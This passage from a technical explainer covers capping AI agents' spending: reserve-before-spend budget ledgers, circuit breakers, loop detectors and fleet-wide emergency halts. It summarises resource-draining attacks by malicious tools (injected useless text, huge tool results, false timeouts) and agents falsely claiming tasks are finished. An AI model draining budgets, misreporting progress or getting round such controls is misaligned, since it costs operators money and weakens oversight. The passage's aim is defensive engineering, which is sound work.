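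Raising the spending limit would help those tasks but also let an attacker spend more. Zhou and colleagues found that caps on tokens and tool calls limited the cost of their attack without detecting it, so a victim could still lose up to the full allowance each time.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tried raising the spending limit as the work progressed. A workflow started with a limit of $0.10, which rose to $0.13 once the host had verified seven of ten milestones and to $0.16 once it had verified all ten. Claims of progress from the model or its tools did not raise the limit.

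They ran 24 workflows on Mistral Small 4 under this policy and again under a fixed limit of $0.10, with the other three limits turned off. Agents completed 22 workflows with the progress-based limit and 13 with the fixed one. The fixed limit interrupted nine workflows, while the progress-based limit interrupted none. The progress-based limit raised the average cost per session from 9.9 to 11.3 cents but lowered the cost per completed workflow from about 18 cents to about 12.

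Of the 21 workflows with a usable result under both policies, nine succeeded only under the progress-based limit, and none succeeded only under the other policy. If the policies were equally good, a split that lopsided would occur with probability 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.4%.

The order of the runs complicates this result. The fixed limit allowed 4 successes in 12 when its session came first, and 9 in 12 when it came second and could use cached text. The progress-based limit allowed 11 in 12 either way. The experiment also didn't test a fixed limit of $0.16, so part of the improvement may come from having more money available. Because the workflows were legitimate, the trial doesn't show whether a malicious tool could get an agent to reach milestones while wasting money.

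Zhang and colleagues also searched the code of 3,830 public repositories for MCP servers and the software that carries their messages. Only 71, or 1.9%, contained any recognizable limit on tokens, request rates, tool calls or spending. Of those, 67 had only one kind of limit, and none had all four. The search relied on patterns in the code, but the researchers checked 20 repositories with a match and 20 without, and all 40 were classified correctly.

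This is weak evidence about how many agents run without protection, because the search covered tool servers rather than hosts. Zhang and colleagues argue that the limits belong in the host, which has the task's context and is where usage is billed. A host with strict limits can safely use a server that has none, and an attacker would have no reason to build limits into a malicious server.

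## Budgets that cannot be overspent

A host that learns the cost of a call only after paying for it can overshoot its limit, as happened in Zhang and colleagues' tests. It can prevent this by reserving the most a call could cost before sending it. The spending caps that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer their customers don't work this way, and some spending controls don't stop spending at all.

### Alerts and budgets

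A budget prevents an agent from spending more than a set amount, while an alert only reports that it has spent that much. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Spend limits*, OpenAI sends a notification when spending reaches an alert threshold but continues to serve requests. Once spending reaches a hard limit, requests fail with an error until someone raises the limit or the next month begins. If the invoice agent gets into a loop late on Thursday night and the company has only set an alert, the company keeps paying until somebody reads the message.

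Budgets can also take effect late. OpenAI warns that enforcement isn't instantaneous and that spending can slightly exceed a hard limit. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) reports a delay of about ten minutes for monthly caps on Google's Gemini models, and the customer pays for any usage in that time. At the rate in Mandiant's report, ten minutes would cost more than $8,000. AWS updates the figures behind its budgets at most three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. Customers can have AWS block new servers once a budget runs out, but the block may come half a day late.

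According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, Google enforces the cap for some services using estimated costs at list price, because actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear. Requests already in progress still finish, and the customer pays for them. Each cap covers one service in one project and doesn't stop charges for machines and storage already in use. Such a cap would not have ended the charges for the servers the DN42 agent started.

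*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates a cap that Anthropic applies to a single agent session, including any subagents. Anthropic checks the total between model requests, so the request that crosses the limit still finishes. Avilla gave a research agent a cap of 10 cents, and it stopped at 12 cents after 11 tool calls, before it had written anything. The session kept its files and conversation, so when Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent continued where it had stopped and finished at $1.83. Two cents is a small overshoot, but an overshoot can be as large as the cost of the most expensive single request, and requests cost more when the context is long.

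Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token budget that can be overspent. The model sees a countdown of its remaining tokens as it works, but Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap". Claude may exceed it when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than completing it. The countdown can help the model finish its work before the budget runs out, but it relies on the model to limit its own token use.

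### What to count

A budget can limit several different quantities, and each of them leaves some kinds of waste uncontrolled:

| Limit on | Works against | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | An agent that keeps looping | Steps that are expensive individually |
| Time | An agent that runs unnoticed for days | Many calls made in parallel |
| Tokens | A growing context and long replies | Tool fees, rented servers and differences in price |
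| Money | The bill as a whole | Charges that arrive late, and load on shared services |
| Number of agents | Fan-out | A single agent in a loop, and agents started one after another |

Step limits are the most common substitute for a budget, but Khan's experiments in *Token Budgets* show that they can fail badly at limiting spending. Khan ran the same retry loop with a cap of two cents under five existing controls. Three of them limited steps or turns (to 20, 5 and 4), and the other two tracked cost but checked it only after each call. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 of their runs. Khan's own software, which reserves money before each call, never did. In a related test with a cap of about half a cent, step limits let spending reach almost 14 times the cap. A low enough step limit would have kept spending under the cap in either test, but nobody can work out that limit without knowing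 what each step will cost.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. If they spent at a steady rate, a one-day time limit would have kept the loss to about $4,300. The same limit would not have helped in Mandiant's case, which was over within an hour.

Token limits depend on which tokens the host counts. In Anthropic's example of a three-request task, the countdown falls by 19,000 tokens because it counts each piece of text once. The customer sends about 20,800 tokens and the model generates 15,000, so the provider processes nearly 36,000. The gap between the countdown and the total processed grows with every further request.

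Money is the most direct measure of cost, but it doesn't reflect every kind of harm. A script that the invoice agent starts could query the accounting database ten thousand times for almost nothing and leave the finance department unable to work. Hosts therefore need several limits at once. Each run in the *Bounded Autonomy* experiments had a token budget and limits of 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes.

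### Reserving before spending

*Bounded Autonomy*, by Chen and colleagues, sends every model and tool call through a single part of the host, the gateway. Each model call then goes through four stages:

1. **Reserve.** The gateway counts the tokens in the request and adds the longest reply that the provider will allow. It sets that amount aside. If the balance is too small, it doesn't send the request.
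2. **Dispatch.** The gateway records that it is about to make the call, and then makes it. If it can't find out what happened, the reservation stays in place.
3. **Settle.** When the provider reports the actual usage, the gateway deducts it and returns the rest of the reservation to the account it came from. It does this even if the call achieved nothing.
4. **Release.** The gateway checks the result before passing it to the agent. A result that fails the check still counts as spent.

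The gateway keeps a ledger in which this equation always holds:

H = S + P + A_node + A_ordinary + A_recovery

The total budget for the run, H, is the sum of five terms. S is what the agent has spent, and P is what the gateway has reserved for calls in progress. The other three terms are unspent: tokens granted to particular subtasks, tokens not yet granted to any, and tokens kept for recovery. Every stage moves tokens between terms without creating new ones, and no term can be negative, so S can never exceed H.

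This guarantee holds only if no call uses more tokens than the gateway reserved for it. The gateway has to count the input tokens correctly, and the provider has to enforce the maximum reply length. If a provider reports more usage than the gateway reserved, the gateway ends the run, but the extra tokens have already been used.

Ye and Tan argue that a host can fully enforce limits on steps, calls and time, but can't prevent a single large call from exceeding a budget, because it learns the token count only when the call returns. That is true if the host only checks the remaining budget before the call. If the call has a maximum token count, the host can reserve that amount in advance without knowing how many tokens the call will actually use.

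The price of this protection is that a subtask needs a larger grant than it will spend. Suppose the invoice agent makes three calls to compare the two lists. They cost 3,000, 5,000 and 4,000 tokens, but the gateway has to reserve 6,000, 8,000 and 9,000 for them. With a grant of 17,000 the account develops like this:

| Call | Balance before | Reserved | Spent | Returned | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
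| 1 | 17,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 14,000 |
| 2 | 14,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The subtask spends 12,000 tokens, but a grant of 12,000 would not have been enough. After two calls the account would have held 4,000, and the gateway would have refused the third call because it couldn't reserve 9,000. In general, if call j costs c_j and needs a reservation of q_j, the smallest sufficient grant is the larger of two numbers: the total cost of all the calls, and the highest value of

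c₁ + c₂ + … + c_(j−1) + q_j

over all the calls j. Here that expression is 6,000 for the first call, 11,000 for the second and 17,000 for the third. The 5,000 tokens left at the end go back to the general balance.

The host must choose the grant before it knows what calls the agent will make. Chen and colleagues calculate the required grant for subtasks in past runs without attacks, find a level that covers 95% of the training tasks, adjust it using tasks left out of the fit, and add 2%. If the first request alone needs a bigger reservation, they start from that figure instead. The adjustment formula requires at least 19 training tasks, but one of their five task sets had only three. That set supplied three of the 127 test tasks, so it can't have affected the overall results much.

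### Grants that retries cannot renew

A budget doesn't limit an agent that can get a new one by starting again. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the host divides the task into subtasks before the run, and the agent can't add more. Each subtask has one budget, which the agent keeps drawing on even if it retries, restarts or renames the subtask. The host opens the next subtask only after checking for itself that the current one is complete, for example by looking up a payment in the company's records, so the agent can't get more budget just by reporting success.

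An honest agent may still run out of tokens or hit a fault it did not cause. For these cases, the host keeps 10% of the total in a recovery pool. All the subtasks in a run share this pool and are limited to three recovery attempts in total, one at a time. Unused reservations return to the pool, but the host does not replace what a recovery attempt uses, even if the attempt succeeds. Otherwise, an attacker could interrupt the agent repeatedly and collect a new allowance each time.

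Chen and colleagues tested the system on customer-service tasks with simulated customers. The comparison agent had the same list of subtasks but no budgets. Without an attack, the two did about equally well. Using the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both completed 76% of the tasks, and using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent with budgets completed 86% and the other 83%. Token use differed by less than 2% in both cases. The results for Qwen at the highest intensity of each attack were more mixed:

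| Attack | Tokens without budgets | Tokens with budgets | Success without budgets | Success with budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four injections of useless text into the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | | 3 points lower |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

The system saved the most tokens, 76.9%, in the test with a large tool result. It saved only 5.1% in the test with false errors, partly because there was less to save. Four errors raised the comparison agent's usage by about a fifth over its normal 179,400 tokens. With useless text in the context, the system saved 22.5% but completed far fewer tasks.

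It isn't clear how much of the saving came from the budgets. The protected agent also received a short summary of each finished subtask instead of its history, and its host limited the size of tool results. Either measure would reduce the resources used by a very large result, even without a budget, and Chen and colleagues didn't test them separately.

They did test the recovery pool separately. Averaged over all intensities, the pool raised success from 21% to 58% under the context attack, from 23% to 64% under large tool results and from 31% to 55% under false errors. So the budgets and fault checks alone stopped most of the attacked tasks before they were complete. The agents used less than 40% of the tokens in the pool, which suggests that a small pool is enough to make a strict budget workable, at least when an attack is limited to a few injections.

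### Dividing a budget among several agents

When an agent delegates work, the budgets of its child agents must add up to no more than its own. Ye and Tan call this a conservation law and recommend holding back 10% to 15% for coordination and surprises. Suppose the company allows 100,000 tokens for three agents that check invoices, keeps 10,000 in reserve and gives each agent 30,000. If the first finishes after using 18,000, the unused 12,000 return to the reserve, which then holds 22,000 for any agent that runs short.

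Ye and Tan tried this with researcher, analyst and report-writer agents on 50 topics, and the allocated budgets never added up to more than the total. But one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the host stopped it, because the host checked usage only after each action. So the host must also refuse any call that a child agent's own budget can't cover.

In another of their experiments, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. Pairs with a contract used 90% fewer tokens on average than pairs without one (3,461 compared with 34,606), and the variance was 525 times lower. Pairs with a contract solved 37 problems, and pairs without one solved 42. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

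The token budget probably had little to do with the saving, because it was 50,000 tokens, about 14 times the average use. The pairs with a contract were also limited to three rounds of revision instead of six, and they saw their remaining allowance in their prompts. The experiment is better evidence for limiting rounds, and perhaps for telling agents what they have left, than for capping tokens.

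Agents can also draw on one shared balance, but then the order of events matters. Suppose three agents share 60 units and each expects to need up to 31. The first agent checks the balance, finds 60 and sends its request. Before it receives a reply, the second agent and then the third do the same. Each call uses 23 units, so together they spend 69.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan reproduced this race with real model calls, using units of a thousandth of a cent, and compared it with three sound designs. Two use a lock to make checking and reserving a single step that no other agent can interrupt. The third gives each child a separate budget, which Khan tested at two sizes.

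| Design | Total budget | Children that ran | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check first, record spending afterwards | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared balance with a lock, in Python | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared balance with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate budgets, in Rust | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate budgets, in Rust | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

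The locked Rust version spent so little because Khan gave it a much shorter prompt. Khan also set the model to be as predictable as possible, so the 30 runs of each design are closer to one demonstration repeated than to 30 independent results. The demonstration is still convincing because the cause of the overspending is clear. The faulty design stays within budget whenever the balance is 69 or more, so it could pass every test and fail later when someone lowers the budget.

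The sound designs have drawbacks too. With separate budgets of 20 units each, no child could reserve 31, so none did any work even though the total would have covered one of them. The locked versions refused the second and third children's reservations immediately. In the Python version, if the second child had waited until the first call settled, 37 units would have been available, enough for it to proceed. A shared balance also favors whichever child reserves first. In another of Khan's tests, four subagents together stayed within a shared budget of five cents, but one made 11 calls and another made 2.

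Khan wrote the main version in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject any program that copies a budget or uses it again after dividing it, so the programmer can't cause the race by forgetting a lock. This protects against mistakes in the code but doesn't make the limit tighter. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter did just as well, with no overspending in 30 runs. Most companies with one agent per task don't need anything more elaborate, provided the counter reserves budget before the agent spends it.

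The counter also has to survive a restart. Docker, the container software company, lets an agent and the sub-sessions it delegates to share limits on money, tokens or working time. It keeps the running totals in memory, so a session resumed after a server restart gets a fresh budget. The host in *Bounded Autonomy* stores every grant permanently so that a restart does not erase them. Khan's budget exists in only one running program. A company running agents on several machines would need a shared reservation service, which Khan outlines but did not build.

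### Where a reservation goes wrong

A cautious host reserves much more than it needs. The default estimate in *Token Budgets*, which is based on the length of the text, is roughly four to six times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the average was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so a minority of calls accounts for much of the excess. The host releases the unused part after each call, but no other call can use it until then, so near the end of a budget the host refuses calls it could have afforded. In one live test with a cap of five cents, the host served 22 tasks, refused 18 and finished with almost a cent unspent, enough for about five more tasks at the average price so far.

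More accurate estimates take more time or effort. Adjusting the estimate based on earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1. Having the provider count the tokens first brought it close to 1, but added between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds to every call. Both methods still require reserving enough tokens for the longest possible reply. Chen and colleagues reserved 16,000 output tokens for each call to Qwen and 32,000 for each call to DeepSeek, however short the reply was.

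Reasoning models make this worse because they generate text that the user pays for but never sees. Khan puts the hidden text at 5 to 50 times the visible reply and warns that the usual output limit may not cover it, which would make a reservation based on that limit too small. Whether it does depends on the provider. Anthropic describes its limit as a hard cap on all tokens generated in a request, and recommends setting it to at least 64,000 at the model's two highest effort levels. A host can safely reserve that amount, but doing so ties up 64,000 tokens for a call that may use only a few thousand.

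Every budget in the host also relies on the provider's usage figures. Khan simulated a provider that underreports usage, with 1,000 sessions in each condition. No session overspent when the reports were accurate. When they showed half of the true cost, 666 sessions overspent, and when they showed a fifth, all 1,000 did, by an average of 138%. The host can't detect underreporting from its own records. Comparing them with the true bill after every three calls reduced the average overrun in the one-fifth condition to 23%, but this requires billing data that arrives quickly, and AWS's figures may be 12 hours old. Usage figures can also be missing in practice, because when a host cancels a reply partway through, the provider's final figure may never reach it.

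### Fixed caps and limits that adapt

The main argument for a fixed cap is that a company knows its maximum cost in advance. If it runs 1,000 tasks a day with an enforced cap of $2 each, the tasks can't cost more than $2,000 a day, whatever the agents do, even if someone misleads them.

The argument against a hard cap is that normal tasks vary widely in cost. Anthropic recommends recording the usage of a representative sample of tasks before choosing a task budget, and starting from the 99th percentile. A hard cap at that level would still cut off about ten of every 1,000 normal tasks, and these would tend to be the longest ones, on which the company has already spent the most.

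AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends automatic cutoffs for each cycle, task and day, but prefers gradual slowing and requests for approval to a shutdown, so that agents under pressure can continue at a reduced rate. It warns that companies otherwise either let agents spend without limit or restrict them until they can't complete their tasks, but offers no measurements to support this. Slowing an agent down doesn't limit its total spending. An agent that loops at a tenth of its normal speed spends the same amount over ten times as long, though this gives someone more time to notice.

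Requiring approval, by contrast, stops spending until someone decides whether to continue. Avilla's research agent needed 18 times its original cap, and a person reviewing the paused session could reasonably have judged the report worth $1.83. But reviews take someone's attention, and an agent running overnight may have to wait until morning. Zhang and colleagues' progress-based limit avoids the wait by having the host verify milestones, but attackers can target any mechanism that can raise a limit.

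These approaches are compatible if the adjustments stay within a fixed total. Ye and Tan return unused tokens to a common reserve, so one agent's limit can rise without increasing what the group may spend. The recovery pool in *Bounded Autonomy* gives a failing subtask another attempt using money from the original budget. Even Zhang and colleagues' limit had a fixed maximum. A company can let individual limits change within a fixed total and still know the most it could spend. It should set that total high enough to cover an orderly stop, since an agent that uses its last token halfway through a payment can neither finish nor undo it.

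A person who raises the total should set a new figure instead of removing the old one. When someone lifts a cap on Google Cloud by hand, it doesn't apply again until the next month unless they also increase the amount. Lifting a cap to rescue one job may therefore leave every other agent on that service uncapped for the rest of the month. Avilla warns that a session whose budget has been removed can never have another.

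## Circuit breakers, stuck agents and the emergency halt

A budget limits how much a stuck agent can waste, but the agent may use all of it before the host steps in. tianpan.co's *Agent Circuit Breakers* compares a cap on steps to a household fuse, which blows only after the damage is done, and warns that teams tend to respond by raising the cap. A circuit breaker can stop the agent sooner if the host can recognize that the agent is stuck.

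### How a breaker opens and closes

A breaker has three states. It is closed while calls go through, open once failures reach a threshold, and half-open after a waiting period, when the host lets one test call through. The breaker closes if the test succeeds and reopens if it fails.

Suppose the accounting database stops responding. Each call times out after 10 seconds, and the breaker opens after five timeouts in a row. It then stays open for 15 seconds, the period used in *Napkin Problem 11*, a short introduction to circuit breakers.

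| Time | What happens | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 to 0:50 | Five calls in a row time out | Open |
| 0:50 to 1:05 | The host refuses every call | Half-open |
| 1:05 to 1:15 | A test call times out | Open |
| 1:15 to 1:30 | The host refuses every call | Half-open |
| 1:30 | A test call succeeds | Closed |

In the 40 seconds after the breaker first opens, the database receives only one call, which gives it a chance to recover.

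The host also has to decide which errors to count. *Circuit Breaker* points out that some errors are normal and shouldn't trip the breaker. If the invoice agent looks up five suppliers who aren't in the database, five "not found" replies don't mean the database is down.

### Signals that an agent is stuck

Every call succeeded for the agent that kept requesting the payments for the wrong Friday. A breaker that counts errors never opens for an agent like that, so the host needs other signals.

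The simplest is repetition. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reduces each tool call to a short fingerprint of the tool's name and arguments, and compares it with those of the last 20 calls. This catches a loop within three repetitions. The developers added it after agents kept trying to read files that didn't exist, which their existing caps on iterations were too coarse to catch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states the general rule as a formula. A loop exists if

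hash(actionᵢ) = hash(actionⱼ) for some i < j with j − i ≤ W

where the hash is the fingerprint and W is the length of the window. Taken literally, this counts a single repeat as a loop, so most hosts wait for more.

Repeated identical errors are stronger evidence that an agent is stuck. The host in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sends the model a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures. Identical successes never end the run, so the agent with the wrong Friday would get one reminder and then continue to its step limit. The arguments must match exactly, so reading the next page of a long file correctly ends the streak, but adding a space also ends it. tianpan.co recommends putting arguments into a standard form before comparing them, such as by trimming spaces and sorting fields.

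A host can also check whether the task's state has changed, but it's hard to decide which changes should count as progress. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) examined coding runs that were still active after 20,000 tokens. By then 88% had run a test, but only 33% had edited a file. A rule requiring an edit by that point would have flagged two-thirds of the runs, many of which were presumably still reading the code they needed to change.

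The fourth signal is spending per unit of verified progress. Suppose the invoice agent normally spends 5 cents on each invoice. The host could open the breaker once the agent has spent 50 cents since the last invoice the host confirmed as settled. This works no matter how the agent is wasting the money, but only if the host can confirm progress. tianpan.co suggests requiring the agent to report its progress and remaining work every few steps, but agents don't judge these reliably. *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer's screen, found that 64 of their 331 claims to have finished a task were wrong, and that the claims became less reliable as the runs got longer.

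tianpan.co also recommends a ceiling on spending per minute, set from the agent's normal workload. At the rate in Mandiant's case, about $50,000 an hour, an agent would pass a ceiling of $5 a minute in less than half a second. The host would have to estimate the cost of each call itself, because the provider's bill arrives much too late.

### One detector and three cases

The following detector combines repetition, lack of progress and a hard limit. The host runs it after every tool call.

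```
at the start of the task:
    recent = []            # up to 20 of the latest calls
    since_progress = 0     # calls since the last verified progress
    total = 0

after each tool call:
    total = total + 1
    since_progress = since_progress + 1

    if the host can verify new progress:
        recent = []
        since_progress = 0

    step = (tool, normalized arguments, result)
    add step to recent, and drop the oldest if there are more than 20
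    repeats = number of times step appears in recent

    if total >= 100:
        end the task
    else if repeats >= 5 or since_progress >= 40:
        open the breaker
    else if repeats == 3 or since_progress == 30:
        warn the model
```

Each step includes the call's result because a repeated call may return something new. The model gets a warning first because agents that are briefly stuck can often recover, according to tianpan.co.

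| Case | Warning | Breaker opens |
|---|---|---|
| The same query returns the same list | Call 3 | Call 5 |
| Polling, and the reply is always "running" | Call 3 | Call 5 |
| Polling, and the reply shows the percentage complete | Call 30 | Call 40 |
| A search with new wording each time | Call 30 | Call 40 |

The detector catches the true loop after five calls and an agent that alternates between two calls after nine. With a window of 20, no step in a cycle of five or more different steps appears five times, so only the progress rule can stop that cycle.

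Polling produces a false alarm. If a data export takes an hour and the agent checks it once a minute, the breaker opens after four minutes. A reply that shows the percentage complete postpones the false alarm but doesn't prevent it, unless the host counts a higher percentage as progress. A reply that includes the current time has the same effect, and would also hide a real loop. The best remedy is for the host to wait for the export itself, with a separate time limit, so that status checks never reach the detector.

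In the last case, the agent is looking for a purchase-order number that doesn't exist. It searches for "Acme order number", then "PO Acme", then "Acme purchase order", and finds nothing each time. No two calls match, so the repetition rule never applies. With the context sizes used earlier (4,000 tokens at the start and 2,000 more per call), the model has processed a total of 1.72 million tokens by the fortieth call, compared with 40,000 by the fifth. Comparing only the results would catch this loop sooner, but it would also stop an agent that checked five invoices and correctly found no mismatches.

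*CURA* describes loops of this kind. Three agents kept reopening the same spreadsheet wizard about every 15 steps while switching between menus, macros and scripts. The study tested a rule that looked for long stretches of recurring three-action sequences with few new ones. The rule agreed with manual review on 12 of 15 long runs, but it wrongly flagged an agent that was formatting table cells one by one, and it missed agents that rotated through different wrong approaches. *CURA* concludes that a breaker needs a sign of progress, such as a milestone or a changed file, as well as action statistics.

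### How often detectors are wrong

Agents that repeat themselves are more likely to fail, but repetition is often a poor reason to end a run. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as any call that repeats an earlier one and gets the same result. Across six models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. For Qwen3-8B, a small model, 85% of looping runs failed, so a host that stopped the agent at the first repeat would seldom have interrupted a successful run. For the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% failed, so more than half of the stops would have been mistakes. A rule that works well with a weak model may therefore produce more false alarms after an upgrade to a stronger one.

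Waiting for a third occurrence helps, but how much depends on the task. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counted runs in which an agent took the same action in the same situation at least three times:

| Tasks | Runs with such repetition | Of these, succeeded anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text simulation | 44 of 134 | 14 |
| Map reading | 64 of 100 | 3 |
| Cooking | 51 of 100 | 7 |

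If a host had ended every run at the third occurrence, the decision would have been a mistake for about 5% of the map-reading runs it stopped and about 32% of the household runs it stopped.

Warning a stuck agent is less disruptive than ending its run, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. *RADAgent* (2026), an agent for genetic analysis, warned its model 14 times, and the loop stopped in 12 of those cases. The other two continued to the cap on calls. Chen and colleagues got much weaker results with Qwen3-8B. A blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result raised task success only from 25.1% to 25.3%, and the model still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks. Having the model reflect when it was stuck didn't help either.

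The difference may be due to how much work the agents had left. *RADAgent*'s model tended to repeat a call after its work was done, and the nudge made it write a summary. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the agent still had a problem to solve, and blocking a wrong step didn't show it what to do instead.

Compaction makes loops more common. When Chen and colleagues removed the agent's latest call from its context, the model repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the call was left in. Over whole runs, though, a summary of every past action hardly reduced looping, so the host should keep its own record and not rely on the model to consult one. Training the model on its own loops cut the share of tasks with loops from 57.3% to 6.1% and the average number of steps from 15 to under 5, with about the same success rate. Companies that use a commercial model usually can't train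 it this way.

Some researchers try to predict failure directly instead of detecting loops. *E-valuator* (2025) applies a statistical test after each step, designed to limit how often it stops a run that would have succeeded. On mathematics problems it saved 16% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, so tokens per correct answer fell by only about 2%. Another system, FailFast–RestartSmart, restarts unpromising runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites token savings of 14.6% to 20.4% for this system, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

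The same paper warns that such predictors may mostly learn which tasks are hard. That is enough to score well on a test that mixes easy and hard tasks, but it doesn't show that a particular run has gone wrong, and restarting a hard task doesn't make it easier. FailFast–RestartSmart partly addressed this by including pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task in training.

Length alone is a weak signal too. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that one coding agent's failed runs were 31% and 82.5% longer than its successful ones on two benchmarks, but another agent's were only 12.6% and 18.5% longer. With a gap as small as the second agent's, a host can't infer much from the length of an individual run.

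### Why a hard limit is still necessary

No stuck-agent detector can be right about every agent, because no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed this in 1936.

Suppose a program, the decider, could always determine whether any given program would stop on a given input. Someone could then write a second program, the contrarian, which takes a program's code as input and runs the decider to find out whether that program would stop when given its own code. If the answer is yes, the contrarian runs forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When the contrarian is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of the decider's answer. The decider is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

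The halting problem also applies to an agent that can run code. Someone could ask the agent to run an arbitrary program and report when it ends. A detector that could always determine whether the agent will finish could also tell whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do for every program.

This result rules out a detector that is right about all possible programs, but not one that is right about nearly every invoice task. The usual obstacle is that the host can't know whether the next search will find the missing document. A hard limit avoids both problems because the host only has to count.

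But the limit must cover the whole loop. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for costly loops without an effective limit. Their tool reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68 in 47 projects. One program kept calling the model as long as the model requested more tool calls. Its only forced exit left an inner loop while the outer one continued. A scan like this can find a missing or misplaced limit before anyone runs the agent. The study excluded loops that are visible only in an agent's behavior, such as the search for the missing order number.

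A hard limit also stops agents that are doing well. Six of the failed runs in *CURA* reached the step cap. Four were stuck in loops, but the other two were still making progress.

### Closing the breaker again

A successful test call is good evidence that a service has recovered and the breaker can close. It is no evidence that a stuck agent has recovered, because the agent's calls may have succeeded all along. Waiting doesn't help a stuck agent much either, since an overloaded database may recover in 15 seconds but a damaged record won't repair itself.

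Before closing the breaker, somebody should confirm that the cause has changed. In Mandiant's case, that could mean repairing the damaged record, running the formatting tool on it once and checking the output. If the agent was looking for a missing document, someone could supply it or tell the agent to skip that invoice. The host can decide to close the breaker when it can check the repair automatically. Otherwise a person has to decide. The agent should not be able to close the breaker by reporting that it has a new plan.

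The terminal coding agent lets its user choose "Allow" or "Break". "Allow" permits the repeated action once and then detection resumes, so a mistaken approval results in only one more call. For agents that run unattended, a similar half-open state could allow five calls and require the agent to reach one milestone that the host can verify. If the agent doesn't reach it, the breaker opens again.

tianpan.co prefers handing the task over to ending it. The host freezes the agent's state and passes the partial work to a person or a more capable model. This saves work that may have been expensive, but each false alarm then takes up a reviewer's time. The reviewer also needs to know what the agent completed and why it stopped, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends including in any report of failure. Resuming with the same model and the same context is a poor bet, since Chen and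 colleagues' model kept proposing old calls even when a blocker refused them.

### When a breaker blocks too much

Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, argues in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (2022) that breakers can make an outage worse. He describes a database split into three parts, which hold names from A to H, I to R and S to Z. A surge in requests for names beginning with A overloads the first part, while the other two still work. If the breaker opens, users of the other two parts lose a service that was working for them, but if it stays closed, it does nothing to relieve the first part.

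Brooker argues that modern systems are built to fail in parts, and that a circuit breaker turns a partial failure into a complete one. Suppose a breaker opens when half of recent calls fail, and one part of the service is overloaded and fails every call it receives. If that part receives 70% of the calls, the breaker opens and also blocks the 30% that would have succeeded. If it receives only 30%, the breaker stays closed and callers continue to overload it.

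The usual reply is to use separate breakers. A breaker for each tool keeps a broken currency converter from blocking the database, but it doesn't help Jane and Tracy, because everyone uses the same tool. A breaker for each part of the database would help them, but the caller generally doesn't know how the database is divided, so the database would have to name the overloaded part in its error messages. A breaker for each tenant, meaning each customer of a shared service, works when faults tend to affect one customer at a time. However, each separate breaker counts only some of the failures. With 100 tenants and a threshold of five failures, a database that is completely down could receive 500 failing calls before every breaker opens.

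*Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) discusses another solution, suggested by readers, in which the breaker blocks only retries and still sends every first attempt. Jane's and Tracy's requests would then get through. This works less well when the caller is an agent, because a model that rewords a failed request makes a retry look like a first attempt.

Brooker's objection is easier to answer for stuck agents, because the host can match each call to its task. A breaker for each task can stop the agent with the wrong Friday and leave the rest running. The host still needs a breaker for each tool for faults that affect many tasks, and a proxy shared by all the agents can run these breakers.

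### Halting a whole fleet

Sometimes an operator needs to stop every agent at once, for instance when an update has broken a tool they all use and nobody yet knows which tasks it affects. An emergency halt is a circuit breaker that a person opens by hand. It deliberately turns a partial failure into a total outage, because the operator can't tell quickly enough which agents are healthy.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that does this, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. A monitoring system or a staff member identifies a job that has to stop, and Control Room receives the job's number. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks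 whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because that software caches recent permissions. OpenAI aims to make it immediate.

Control Room fails closed, so if it breaks down or someone tampers with it, the jobs it covers get no output until it is working again. This suits research jobs, which can usually resume later. An outage in the halt system would do more harm to a company whose agents pay suppliers. OpenAI's customer services are outside Control Room and have their own shutdown procedures.

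The money lost before a halt takes effect is

loss = spending rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

At $50,000 an hour, the loss grows like this:

| Total delay | Loss |
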